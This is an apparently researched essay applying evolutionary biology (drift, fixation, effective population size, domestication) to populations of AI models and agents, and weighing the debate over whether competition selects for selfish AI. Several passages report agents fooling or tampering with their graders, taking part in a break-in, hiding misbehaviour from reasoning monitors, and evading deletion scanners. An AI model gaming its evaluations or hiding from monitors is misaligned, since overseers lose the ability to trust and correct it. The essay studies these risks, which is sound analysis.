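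The agents had to learn which colours of food were safe in worlds with one to four seasons, and the safe colours changed with the season. When larger networks used more energy, the four-season world produced smaller networks than the worlds with one or two seasons. When network size did not affect energy use, the number of seasons made no significant difference to network size. The researchers attribute the smaller networks to agents in more seasonal worlds collecting too little food to support larger ones. However, agents could not starve. The energy they used was only deducted from their scores, so the result shows the effect of a penalty that the researchers set.

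Selection for learning can also produce networks that perform no better before training than networks that have not evolved. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) trained each network briefly, scored it after training, and gave its offspring the weights from before training with some noise added. In one test, networks had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations, they managed about five steps before training, no better than networks that had not evolved. In another test, networks had to learn which attributes belong to which items, such as plants and animals. Evolution didn't improve performance before training there either, but it cut the training needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. The journal eLife assessed the evidence as incomplete. If the result holds, testing such a network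 before training would miss the ability to learn that selection had favoured.

### What AI systems pass on

Fine-tuned language models inherit what their parents learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance and don't consider it a major mechanism of evolution. Hinton and Nowlan argue that it would be difficult because an organism would have to work out which changes to its genes would produce a learned skill in its offspring, and the path from genes to behaviour is too complicated to reverse easily.

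Polyworld has the same obstacle, because its genes do not list individual weights. A fine-tuned model avoids it because training changes the same weights that its descendants inherit, so copying them passes on everything the model learned.

Other layers of an AI population work differently:

- A new base model usually inherits a training recipe but no weights. The energy-cost study is a fairly close match, although its agents also inherit starting weights.
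- A scaffold can contain lessons from earlier work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the record of a parent's failure guides the change that its offspring inherits.
- A running copy adapts to its context, meaning the instructions, documents and results in front of it, while its weights stay fixed. What it learns disappears when the job ends, unless the copy saves it to a memory that later copies load.

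An agent that saves notes for its successors therefore has inherited learning even if nobody ever fine-tunes the model.

### How much selection can convey

Suppose a breeder keeps the best tenth of a population. Knowing that an agent belongs to that tenth narrows down the possibilities by a factor of ten, which is worth

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If each offspring has one parent, selection of this kind adds at most about 3.3 bits per generation to a line of descent, however large the genome is. When luck affects who scores well, it adds less.

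The energy-cost study also keeps a tenth of its agents each generation, so selection conveys at most about 3.3 bits per generation, or 1,330 bits over 400 generations. Each agent goes through 100,000 steps of experience in its life. *Learning and evolution* similarly contrasts the one value that evolution receives for a whole life with the information that a living agent constantly receives through its senses. This sensory information is only an indirect guide to how well the agent is doing. Training a language model adjusts every weight at every step, and a model may have ten billion weights.

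We can't conclude from the number of adjusted weights that training conveys billions of times more information than selection, because all the adjustments in one step come from the same batch of examples and many are redundant or noisy. The limit of 3.3 bits per generation is also less strict when two parents contribute genes, as in the energy-cost study, because an offspring can combine the results of selection in separate lines.

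The number of bits in a choice also does not measure its importance. A company that tests ten versions of a model and releases one makes a choice of only 3.3 bits, but that choice may decide whether its customers get an honest model or one that flatters them. Selection can also act on results that are hard to turn into a training signal, such as a year's profit. The argument supports only the narrower point that selection among finished models can supply a tiny part of the detail in their weights, and the rest has to come from training.

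### Traits with no history of selection

An AI model can therefore have a trait that nobody selected and that never helped any ancestor to spread. GPT-4o's attacks in Masumori and Ikegami's grid simulation are an example if, as they think, such habits come from training on human text. Similarly, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to exploit faults in the tests, even if it never competes with another model.

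Lenski and colleagues' Avida populations evolved the logic function EQU only when simpler functions were also rewarded. A single AI model can acquire a complex ability through training, without ancestors that benefited from the intermediate stages.

A model's selfish behaviour may come from its training data, so it is not by itself evidence that competition has favoured selfishness. Even if Boudry and Friederich are right that selection under human control will not favour selfish systems, models could still acquire selfish habits from data or rewards. Running copies can also learn to cheat from other agents while they work.

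Selection can later act on a habit that a base model acquired by accident. The model's fine-tuned descendants may all start with the habit, and developers or customers may then favour the descendants in which it is strongest. In the energy-cost study, by contrast, an agent's offspring would not inherit a habit that the agent acquired only in training.

### Is a neural network enough?

A simulated agent with a neural network is not necessarily a better model of AI learning than one without. Hamon and colleagues' agents and JaxLife's agents have fixed weights and short-term memory, so they resemble running copies of a language model, but they reveal little about how training shapes a model. Some Avida organisms, which have no neural networks, show clearer learning than many neural agents.

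Neural agents that train during life are a better analogue, particularly for base models. Their inheritance still doesn't match that of fine-tuned models, because offspring in Polyworld, Le's world and the energy-cost study don't inherit what a parent learned.

The studies also differ in the source of the training signal. Ackley and Littman's agents learned from an evolved evaluation network and Le's from an evolved teacher, so past selection influenced what they learned to do. In the energy-cost study, the researchers set the reward, as AI developers do, but they also used total reward to choose the parents, so training and selection favored the same behavior. A language model may be trained on one objective and then kept in use because customers like something else about it. To study that in a simulated world, researchers would have to train agents for one goal, let them reproduce according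 to another, and give offspring the trained weights.

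## Population size, chance and the number of distinct AI models

A useful new variant can die out through bad luck. A mutation may help an agent find food, but a rival may kill that agent before it has offspring. Biologists call such chance changes in a population genetic drift. Drift matters more in a small population, where a few accidents can decide which variants survive, than in a large one, where good and bad luck mostly cancel out.

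### The odds for a single variant

Suppose a population always has N members, each with one parent, and a mutation gives one member an advantage of s. If s is 0.02, members with the mutation leave 2% more offspring on average than the others do. Without further mutations, the variant eventually either dies out or spreads to the whole population, which biologists call fixation. The chance of fixation is roughly

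(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

*Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* (2023) gives a general version of this formula for a variant that starts with any share of the population. A single mutant starts with a share of 1/N. If it has no advantage, its chance of fixation is also 1/N, because every member of the population is equally likely to be the one whose descendants take over.

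With 20 members and an advantage of 2%, the top of the fraction is 0.0392 and the bottom is 0.551, so the probability that the improvement spreads to the whole population is about 0.071. Without the advantage, it would be 0.05. The advantage therefore raises the probability only slightly, and about 93% of such improvements disappear. With 60,000 members and the same advantage, the bottom of the fraction is almost exactly 1 and the probability is about 0.039. Without the advantage, it would be 0.000017, more than 2,000 times lower.

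A single improvement is thus less likely to take over the large population than the small one. But at the same mutation rate, the large population produces 3,000 times as many new variants, and selection separates better variants from worse ones far more reliably. A variant with a 2% disadvantage has a 0.033 chance of taking over the population of 20, nearly half that of the improvement, but practically no chance in the population of 60,000. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* gives the rule of thumb that a disadvantage of s makes no noticeable difference in a population much smaller than 1/s, which is 50 for a 2% disadvantage.

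The chances also depend on how many members the population replaces at once. The formula above applies to populations that replace everyone in each generation, as most episodic experiments nearly do. If members die and reproduce one at a time, as in Avida, the same 2% advantage gives chances of about 0.060 and 0.020. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) shows that replacing part of the population at each step gives results in between.

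### How large the simulated populations are

About 375 programs fill Tierra's memory early in a run, but more can fit if they evolve to be shorter. If every program shrank from 80 instructions to 22, the same memory would hold about 1,360. In Avida, experimenters usually choose the population size, often a few thousand. The table applies the fixation formula to populations of different sizes.

| Population | Members | Chance of fixation with no advantage | With a 2% advantage | Times higher |
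|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic market | 20 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 1.4 |
| JaxLife, largest setting | 256 | 0.0039 | 0.039 | 10 |
| Tierra, early in a run | 375 | 0.0027 | 0.039 | 15 |
| Hamon and colleagues' world, at its limit | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 39 |
| Avida, EQU experiment | 3,600 | 0.00028 | 0.039 | 141 |
| Largest world of Bejjani and colleagues | 60,000 | 0.000017 | 0.039 | 2,350 |

These figures only illustrate the effect of size, because they are based on populations in which every member competes equally with every other, while in most of these worlds agents compete mainly with their neighbours. Advantages can also be much larger than 2%. An Avida organism that evolves the AND function runs four times as fast, so chance has much less influence on whether AND spreads.

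### What chance did to small Avida populations

In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) evolved Avida populations of 10 to 10,000 organisms for 250,000 generations, with 100 populations at each size. Of the populations of 10 organisms, 47 died out, as did one of the populations of 20. No population of 30 or more died out.

The surviving populations of ten had evolved the most abilities, with a median of four logic functions, compared with none at sizes between ten and 1,000 and one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000. In small populations, selection was too weak to remove slightly harmful extra instructions, so these accumulated, and later mutations could make them useful. Large populations also evolved longer genomes, but mostly through rare insertions that were immediately useful.

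The extra code also explains the extinctions. Longer genomes had more mutations per generation, and in the populations that died out, harmful mutations built up until no offspring could reproduce. The median of four functions excludes these extinct populations, which were almost half of the smallest ones. The small populations also lost their advantage when LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions. These results are therefore poor evidence that testing only ten variants of an agent encourages innovation.

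Chance also affects which designs a population can keep. LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, compared genomes from populations of 100 and 10,000. The large populations had evolved higher fitness. But when they moved the genomes into new populations of 50 for 1,000 generations, genomes from the large populations lost a median of 6% of their fitness, while those from the small populations lost 1%.

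The difference came from slightly harmful mutations, which selection in a small population often fails to remove. These made up 31% of all possible single mutations to a typical genome from a large population, but only 11% for one from a small population. A small population can't maintain a design that depends on many small refinements, so it evolves one in which most harmful mutations are serious enough for selection to remove. A prompt that is good because of many small improvements could deteriorate in the same way if a handful of agents kept copying and rewording it.

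### Worlds with up to 60,000 neural agents

Bejjani and colleagues directly tested how the size of a world and its population affects neural agents. Each agent had its own network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory. The worlds were square grids with 64 to 1,024 cells a side. The researchers increased the starting population in proportion to the area, from 128 agents to 32,768, and ran each world for two million steps or until every agent was dead.

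Agents needed water, energy and biomass, a material that parents had to share with their offspring. The total amount of biomass never changed, and an agent that died left its biomass where it died. In a world with a beach, each agent without a compass that got lost and died inland moved biomass from the water to the land, so the water could support fewer agents. In one run on the 256-cell grid, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps, leaving nearly all the biomass on the beach.

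Any agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water would have had plenty of food. In a similar run, the researchers gave the agents a compass, and some began making such trips after about 150,000 steps. They had cleared the beach by 200,000 steps, and the population survived to the end. The researchers counted inland gathering as having evolved when the biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. They ran each combination of world size and compass setting four times:

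| Cells a side | Starting agents | Gathering evolved, with compass | Died out, with compass | Gathering evolved, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

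Gathering starts sooner in large worlds, although the paper's main text includes both this claim and its opposite in consecutive sentences. In an analysis of 192 runs on 128-cell and 512-cell grids, gathering appeared at about six times the rate in the larger worlds, and populations there died out at about one twenty-fifth of the rate. In the four-run experiments, the earliest gathering began on the smallest grid, after about 10,000 steps. But half of the runs with a compass on that grid never developed gathering, so comparing only the successful runs would make small worlds look faster than they are.

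The number of agents at the start made little difference. On the 256-cell grid, populations that began with 128 agents reached an average peak of 3,178, compared with 4,026 for those that began with 8,192, and gathering evolved about equally often. Within 50,000 steps, the populations settled at similar sizes, which depended on the resources available. With more initial biomass on the same grid, the average peak rose from about 1,600 agents to 5,350, gathering evolved more reliably, and fewer populations died out. This suggests that population size matters even when the area stays the same, although the extra food may also have helped directly.

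Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared four worlds of 512 cells a side, 16 of 256 and 64 of 128, keeping the total area and total number of starting agents the same. When agents had a compass, gathering evolved in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones. It was unreliable in the smallest worlds, where many populations died out.

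This rules out simple averaging, but it may not require a new kind of ecological process. A 512-cell world has the area of sixteen 128-cell worlds. If each of those sixteen areas had a one-in-four chance of producing agents that gather, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.75^16 ≈ 0.99

The descendants of those agents can then spread throughout a connected world, but they cannot carry a discovery from one separate world to another. Similarly, a hundred AI teams that share their prompts are more likely to all end up with a rare improvement than a hundred that work in isolation, though shared prompts can spread faults just as widely.

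In a separate set of experiments, agents lived in an ocean and could attack each other. Agents that could see the cells around them attacked in only about 1.5% of their actions and made about 0.75 kills per attack. An attack kills every agent in a three-by-three square, so kills per attack is not quite the share of attacks that succeeded. On the largest grid, blind agents attacked about four times as often as sighted agents and made only 0.24 kills per attack. But on the 128-cell grid, blind agents made 0.85 kills per attack, more than sighted agents did. High kill rates among blind agents sometimes came from crowding, so a high rate alone does not show skill.

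Sight also supported much larger populations. On the largest grid, they averaged about 63,000 agents with vision and 23,000 without.

### Two million models with far fewer parents

AI populations are structured very differently. Few organisations can afford to train a large base model from scratch, but many people fine-tune the models they publish. Operators then run huge numbers of identical copies.

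*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. Many entries name the model they came from, so the researchers could draw family trees. One of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were compressed versions. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

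Some family trees are nearly 40 generations deep, but most lines of descent are short. The researchers counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child. In only 40,922 of these (21%) was the parent itself recorded as a fine-tuned child of another model.

Laufer and colleagues measured how similar models are by comparing the descriptions that developers had published, including each model's licence, languages and task. Members of the same family were more alike than models chosen at random. But siblings were usually more alike than parent and child, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose each child inherits 100 traits and changes ten at random. It would differ from its parent in ten traits and from a sibling in up to 20. Siblings would be more alike than parent and child only if many of them had changed in the same way.

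The individual traits also changed in consistent directions:

- Licences changed in 15% of recorded inheritances, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to more open ones. Some of these changes may break the terms of the parent's licence.
- Lists of supported languages became shorter and shifted towards English.
- The stated task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of these changes fitted a single ordering of tasks.
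- Documentation became shorter, with a child's about half as long as its parent's. In about 30% of derived models, it contained a phrase indicating that software had written it.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market and social pressures explain these trends, but their evidence doesn't show that selection among models explains them. If thousands of developers each fine-tune a multilingual model for English, English-only models become common even if every model is equally likely to have descendants. To show selection, researchers would have to find that English-only models leave more descendants than otherwise similar multilingual models.

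The resemblance between siblings may also be partly superficial, because developers who use the same software to fine-tune a model may publish similar automatically generated descriptions even if the models behave differently. The study did not compare the models' weights, and it could not include relationships that developers had not recorded. It also treated different sizes of the same company's model as separate families.

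### Effective population size

Biologists calculate an effective population size for uneven populations like this. It is the size of an idealised population that would experience as much genetic drift as the real one, if every member of the idealised population had the same chance of leaving offspring. The effective size is usually smaller than the actual size. The version of the fixation formula in *Information encoded in gene-frequency trajectories* (2023) uses the effective size to measure how strongly selection acts.

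One reason for the difference is that some parents have far more offspring than others. In an idealised population with N parents, two randomly chosen offspring have the same parent with a probability of 1/N. The 191,072 fine-tuned models that Laufer and colleagues counted form about 18.3 billion possible pairs. In 119.8 million of these pairs, or 0.66%, both models have the same parent. That is the result we would expect from

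1 / 0.0066 ≈ 152

equally popular parents. The average fine-tuned model in this group has about 1,250 siblings.

This estimate is rough because it combines models from several years. The popular parents may also have been better, so their success may not have been all luck. But traits that had nothing to do with a parent's popularity spread much as they would if the parent had been chosen by chance. If developers choose a model because it writes good code, its odd habits also pass to thousands of descendants.

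Population crashes reduce the effective size as well. Over several generations, it is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes, which depends heavily on the smallest. A population that has 1,000 members for nine generations and ten members for one has an effective size of

10 / (9/1000 + 1/10) ≈ 92

although its average size is 901. Something similar happens when a company releases a much better base model and developers abandon their old models to build on the new one. The next generation may be just as numerous, but it descends from fewer ancestors.

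Counting running copies inflates the population size most. Suppose five models compete for customers, and each has a million copies at work. If each model's copies are identical, the five million copies include only five heritable variants. When a company retires one of the models, a million copies disappear at once. With N = 5, the fixation formula gives a model with a 2% advantage a 0.22 chance of taking over, barely above the 0.20 it would have with no advantage. (The formula is only approximate for so few members.) With N = 5 million, the same model would seem almost certain to take over, but only because we had counted copies that don't win or lose separately.

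Extra copies of a model reduce the effect of luck in which problems come up. A single agent in the arithmetic market could go bankrupt after a few unusually hard problems, but a million copies of a model attempt so many problems that their average performance closely reflects the model's ability. Extra copies don't protect the model from a badly timed release, a lawsuit or an executive's decision to cancel it.

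A large advantage can also overcome chance in a tiny population, but not reliably. In a population of five whose members reproduce and die one at a time, a single variant that leaves twice as many copies as each of the others has about a 52% chance of taking over.

The right number also depends on the trait. Suppose a thousand companies run agents on the same base model, each with its own prompt. Selection can act on up to a thousand variants of a habit that comes from the wording of a prompt, but on only one variant of a habit that comes from the model's weights. If a habit from the weights is harmful, selecting among prompts may suppress it, but no agent in the population has weights without it.

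## Who decides what survives: scarce resources, designers and markets

The number of distinct variants affects how reliably selection works, but not which traits it favours. The favoured traits depend on what an entity has to do to leave copies and on who, if anyone, judges whether it has succeeded. Nobody judges the programs in Tierra, whereas a few managers at an AI company can retire a model that millions of people use.

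### From scarce memory to paying customers

We can place digital organisms, neural agents and AI systems on a rough scale that runs from implicit fitness to fitness that people impose:

| Source of fitness | Example | What people decide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce memory and processor time | Tierra | How the system shares out time and frees memory | Which ways of copying succeed |
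| An energy threshold | Hamon and colleagues' world | How much energy an agent needs to reproduce | How agents get it |
| Task rewards | Avida | Which logic functions speed a program up | How programs perform them |
| A benchmark | The Darwin Gödel Machine | The test and the formula for choosing parents | How agents raise their scores |
| A developer's decision | Release or retirement of a model | Which models to keep | Traits that nobody checks |
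| Buyers' choices | Companies that pay for AI agents | What each buyer will pay for | The combined effect of all the purchases |

Buyers fit awkwardly at the end of this scale. Each one chooses deliberately, but nobody chooses the combined effect of millions of purchases. Much of the argument about AI evolution is over whether that combined effect selects more like a breeder or more like a habitat.

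Both self-replicating programs and neural agents can have either implicit or imposed fitness. Tierra's programs and Hamon and colleagues' neural agents have implicit fitness. Fitness is imposed on Avida's rewarded programs and on the neural agents in the energy-cost study, where researchers chose parents by score. An experimenter can make Avida's fitness implicit by emptying its reward list. A researcher studying how open competition affects AI agents would therefore choose a model first by its source of fitness, and then by whether it runs on instructions or weights.

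Ray objected to simulators that copy the creatures' genomes, because they must then also control selection. He wrote that such artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". Freely evolving creatures find ways to exploit each other that no experimenter would think of.

Tierra's parasites support this, since nobody rewarded parasitism. But a simulator can copy agents without imposing a measure of success. In Hamon and colleagues' simulation, no rule favoured agents that travelled or agents that foraged in one place. Both strategies evolved because of how the agents changed each other's food supply. Imposed fitness also doesn't always produce less complexity. Avida's graded rewards led to programs that could perform the logic function EQU, while complexity in Tierra levelled off.

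Populations under imposed rules can also invent strategies, some of them unwelcome. Tierra's programs learned to claim twice the memory they needed because Ray's time-sharing rule gave them more processor time for doing so. A benchmark for AI agents sets what earns a high score, but agents can still earn it in ways the designers did not foresee. Ray's argument is most useful as a warning that researchers who study only populations with imposed fitness may never see the exploitation that open competition produces.

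### Does competition between companies select for selfish AI?

Hendrycks argues that competition between companies, and between armed forces, is already enough to favour selfish AI. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better on some jobs, and other companies will copy it. People are also more likely to switch off agents when it is easy to do so, so the agents that are hard to do without remain. Hendrycks doesn't assume that the agents intend any of this. A few careful developers can't stop the process, because less careful ones will outcompete them.

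Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The neural networks that replaced such programs are more capable and much harder to understand. This change is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they or their customers will prefer systems that work against them.

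Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. The prediction that AIs will be selfish relies on blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. By that test, AI models are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release, while house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Developers who discard disobedient models should therefore get more obedient ones, just as breeders got gentler dogs.

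Boudry and Friederich argue that a domesticated system's traits depend on what its breeders want, so competition alone is no reason to expect selfishness. They point out that such a system is not necessarily safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal AI.

Competition might still force companies to release systems that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation, which became safer in a fiercely competitive market. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

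But airlines suffer for their failures because crashes are public and investigators find out who was responsible. Many AI failures are much harder to see. A customer who can't check a system's legal advice won't drop the system over its errors, and may prefer one that agrees with them. Aviation is therefore a reassuring comparison only for failures that buyers notice or regulators investigate.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences between AI and a reactor. AI has far more uses, and therefore far more ways to fail, and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich reply that wide use also brings many kinds of testing, and that breeders managed for centuries without knowing any genetics. The second reply is only partly comforting, since their own example of breeding gone wrong is potato varieties that turned poisonous.

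Boudry and Friederich also consider a model that understands how people select models and pretends to be docile. Such a model must already be selfish, they argue, so selection can't have made it selfish. That is true, but training could produce the first trace of selfishness, as it apparently produced the habits that Masumori and Ikegami saw in their grid world. Selection would then only need to favour the models that hid it best. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could be catastrophic, but they would call the process Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers effectively selecting against it.

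### Breeders, ecosystems and open-weight models

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues published *Evolvable AI*, a paper on systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Like Boudry and Friederich, they think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, so they separate breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. They are much less confident than Boudry and Friederich that people will keep control.

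The research described in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* uses both Tierra and Avida as evidence. Only Tierra is evidence about ecosystems in that research's sense of the word. Avida, when its rewards are switched on, is evidence of what a breeder can achieve.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts Tierra as a case of blind evolution but notes that it ran in a sealed simulation. He rejects the claim that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a step towards an ecosystem, because people chose the coding tests that largely decided which agents reproduced. He is right about the published system, whose agents could change their own code but not the tests.

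Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that talk of domestication assumes central control. These models are easy to copy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry replies that selection by many separate people still counts as breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the traditional crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan. He adds that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one type, such as a selfish one.

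The family trees of models on Hugging Face suggest that this last point is too optimistic. Laufer and colleagues found that thousands of separate developers had changed their models in the same directions, for example towards English. Independent selectors can evidently want the same thing or respond to the same costs, so having many of them doesn't guarantee varied results. None of these shared changes was a move towards selfishness, however.

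Müller and colleagues also argue that even if a model starts out docile, others can later select for different traits. A platform may keep the versions that hold users' attention, and a criminal may keep those that get past filters. Boudry answers that people are still choosing these traits, just as tobacco companies chose to make cigarettes addictive, so the harm comes from human motives, not blind evolution.

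That distinction helps identify who is responsible, but it matters less for predicting what AI systems will do. It also leaves out traits that nobody chose. A platform that deliberately keeps whichever chatbot holds users' attention longest may end up with one that encourages delusions, even though no one at the company wanted that.

### Does selecting for ability weaken control?

Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that don't help them escape, such as milk or wool. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reproduces a figure that contrasts this with AI. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also make the systems better at deceiving people and evading their control. This selection could therefore gradually weaken the developers' position.

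Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for ability for decades, and those that beat every grandmaster are no harder to switch off than the early ones. He thinks a drive to escape would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is a poor test of the worry because skill at chess doesn't help a program get out of a computer, whereas skill at programming and computer security does. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their activity understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. The incident shows that capable agents can get around controls without a deliberately programmed drive to do so or a long history of blind selection.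 It isn't evidence of Darwinian selection, because no one had bred these agents for escape over many generations.

Attempts to control self-replicating agents can select for those that evade control. Müller and colleagues compare this with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a scanner deletes 99% of an agent's ordinary copies but only 90% of the copies that are better at hiding. The hiding copies are then ten times as likely to survive each scan. If ordinary copies outnumber them by 1,000 to 1 at the start, and both types reproduce equally fast between scans, they will be equally common after three scans. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a recommendation, made for this reason, that human control over AI reproduction should be central, absolute and complete.

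Boudry agrees about the selection pressure but expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Neither computer viruses nor antivirus software has gained a lasting advantage in decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that humans hunted several large animals to extinction, but thinks this is a poor precedent for AI because those animals had no defenders as clever as the hunters, whereas people could use well-behaved AI to hunt feral AI. That defence works only if enough of the capable systems stay well behaved.

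### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a commentary for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published *Evolvable AI*. In a reply published on 2 July 2026, Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour without understanding what produces it, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters.

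A test can miss a failure that is rare in any one task but frequent across many copies of a model. If a model fails catastrophically on one task in 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. If a million copies then each do one task a day, there will be about ten catastrophic failures a day.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always selected by outward traits. They have, but a badly bred dog is only one animal, and breeders usually have years to notice a fault before it spreads, whereas a model's fault is present in every copy from the first day.

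The two sides also disagree about deception. The reply warns that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry says that a deployed language model only appears to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings is more likely to pass on its genes if it fools a bird, but fooling someone has no effect on a model's future copies.

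This describes a single running copy well, since a copy normally leaves no descendants, but it fits model versions less well. Developers choose between versions partly by test results and users' reactions, so they may keep and build on a version that fakes a result or flatters its users. Boudry's earlier point, that deception is a disadvantage because companies retrain models they catch deceiving, applies only to the deception that people catch. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal it and continued to misbehave.

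Müller and colleagues conclude that the stakes justify regulation before anyone is certain of the risk. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores what people lose by going without a technology, and cites nuclear power as a case where precaution led to deaths. Both sides still want a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how near the danger is.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that nobody can regulate by the breeder–ecosystem distinction until someone makes it measurable. In a separate letter to the same journal, they propose checking five properties of a deployed system:

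1. Can it start new copies by itself?
2. Do its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later copies?
3. Does something vary them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging?
4. Do rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales or the need to avoid detection favour some versions?
5. Can it act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account?

The list is more useful than the pair of labels because a system can have some of these properties without the others. Many companies already have the second, third and fourth properties when they revise their agents' prompts and keep the versions that sell, but they mostly lack the first.

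### The arithmetic market in detail

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, published in October 2026, tests what selection does when those three properties are present and agents can't copy themselves. In each of the 25 rounds, all twenty agents try to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The researchers ran the accuracy market, the token market and a version with no payments ten times each.

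Agents in both markets start with 1,000 units of currency and receive 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. A wrong answer costs 500 in the accuracy market, and each token costs 1 in the token market. An agent goes bankrupt when its balance falls below zero.

We can work out from these rules how strong the pressure was. At the start, agents wrote about 312 tokens per answer. In the token market, an agent that writes this much earns 100 and pays 312, so it loses 212 per round. Starting with a balance of 1,000, it goes bankrupt in the fifth round, when its balance falls to −60.

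In the accuracy market, an agent that is right 37% of the time can expect to lose almost exactly as much:

100 − 0.63 × 500 = −215

The two markets therefore began with about the same financial pressure, but agents could relieve it in different ways. An agent broke even in the accuracy market by answering 80% of problems correctly, and in the token market by writing 100 tokens or fewer.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | No payments |
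|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lines left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market was earning about 70 units per round, so few went bankrupt. The average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units per round, so selection had not finished there, and a longer run might have produced even shorter answers.

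The experiment is convincing because it included a condition without payments, in which the researchers removed two random agents each round and copied prompts from random survivors. Compared with this condition, final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market and significantly lower in the token market, where token use was also significantly lower. The only change the researchers could not attribute to selection was the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

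The agents' ancestry supports the same conclusion. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from one founder. This never happened without payments, even though the researchers replaced agents at practically the same rate. Part of this difference comes from the rule that parents had to be among the five most profitable survivors. With fewer possible parents, lines disappear faster even if profit is mostly luck, but luck would not have lowered accuracy so consistently.

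The researchers could read the evolved prompts. One from the accuracy market tells the agent to double-check its calculations. In the token market, one agent's prompt reads "You are a silent calculator" and another forbids its agent to write a single word.

### What prices add

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nobody asked for wrong answers. This happened because the agents had to write out their working to multiply large numbers reliably, and doing so used tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Biologists call such features correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

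This finding bears on the dispute about domestication. People wrote the payment rule, so the selection was not blind in Boudry and Friederich's sense. The agents never learned the rule and got no feedback, so they couldn't have schemed. Selection still produced a population of agents that took payment for useless work. Human control over reproduction therefore doesn't guarantee that a population will have the traits people want, because the rule they write may reward something else.

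Agents in the arithmetic market also work for someone else, unlike those in the older models. A parasite in Tierra and a forager in Hamon and colleagues' world benefit directly from what they do. An agent in the market survives on payments for a service, so its success depends on the gap between what the customer needs and what the payment rule measures.

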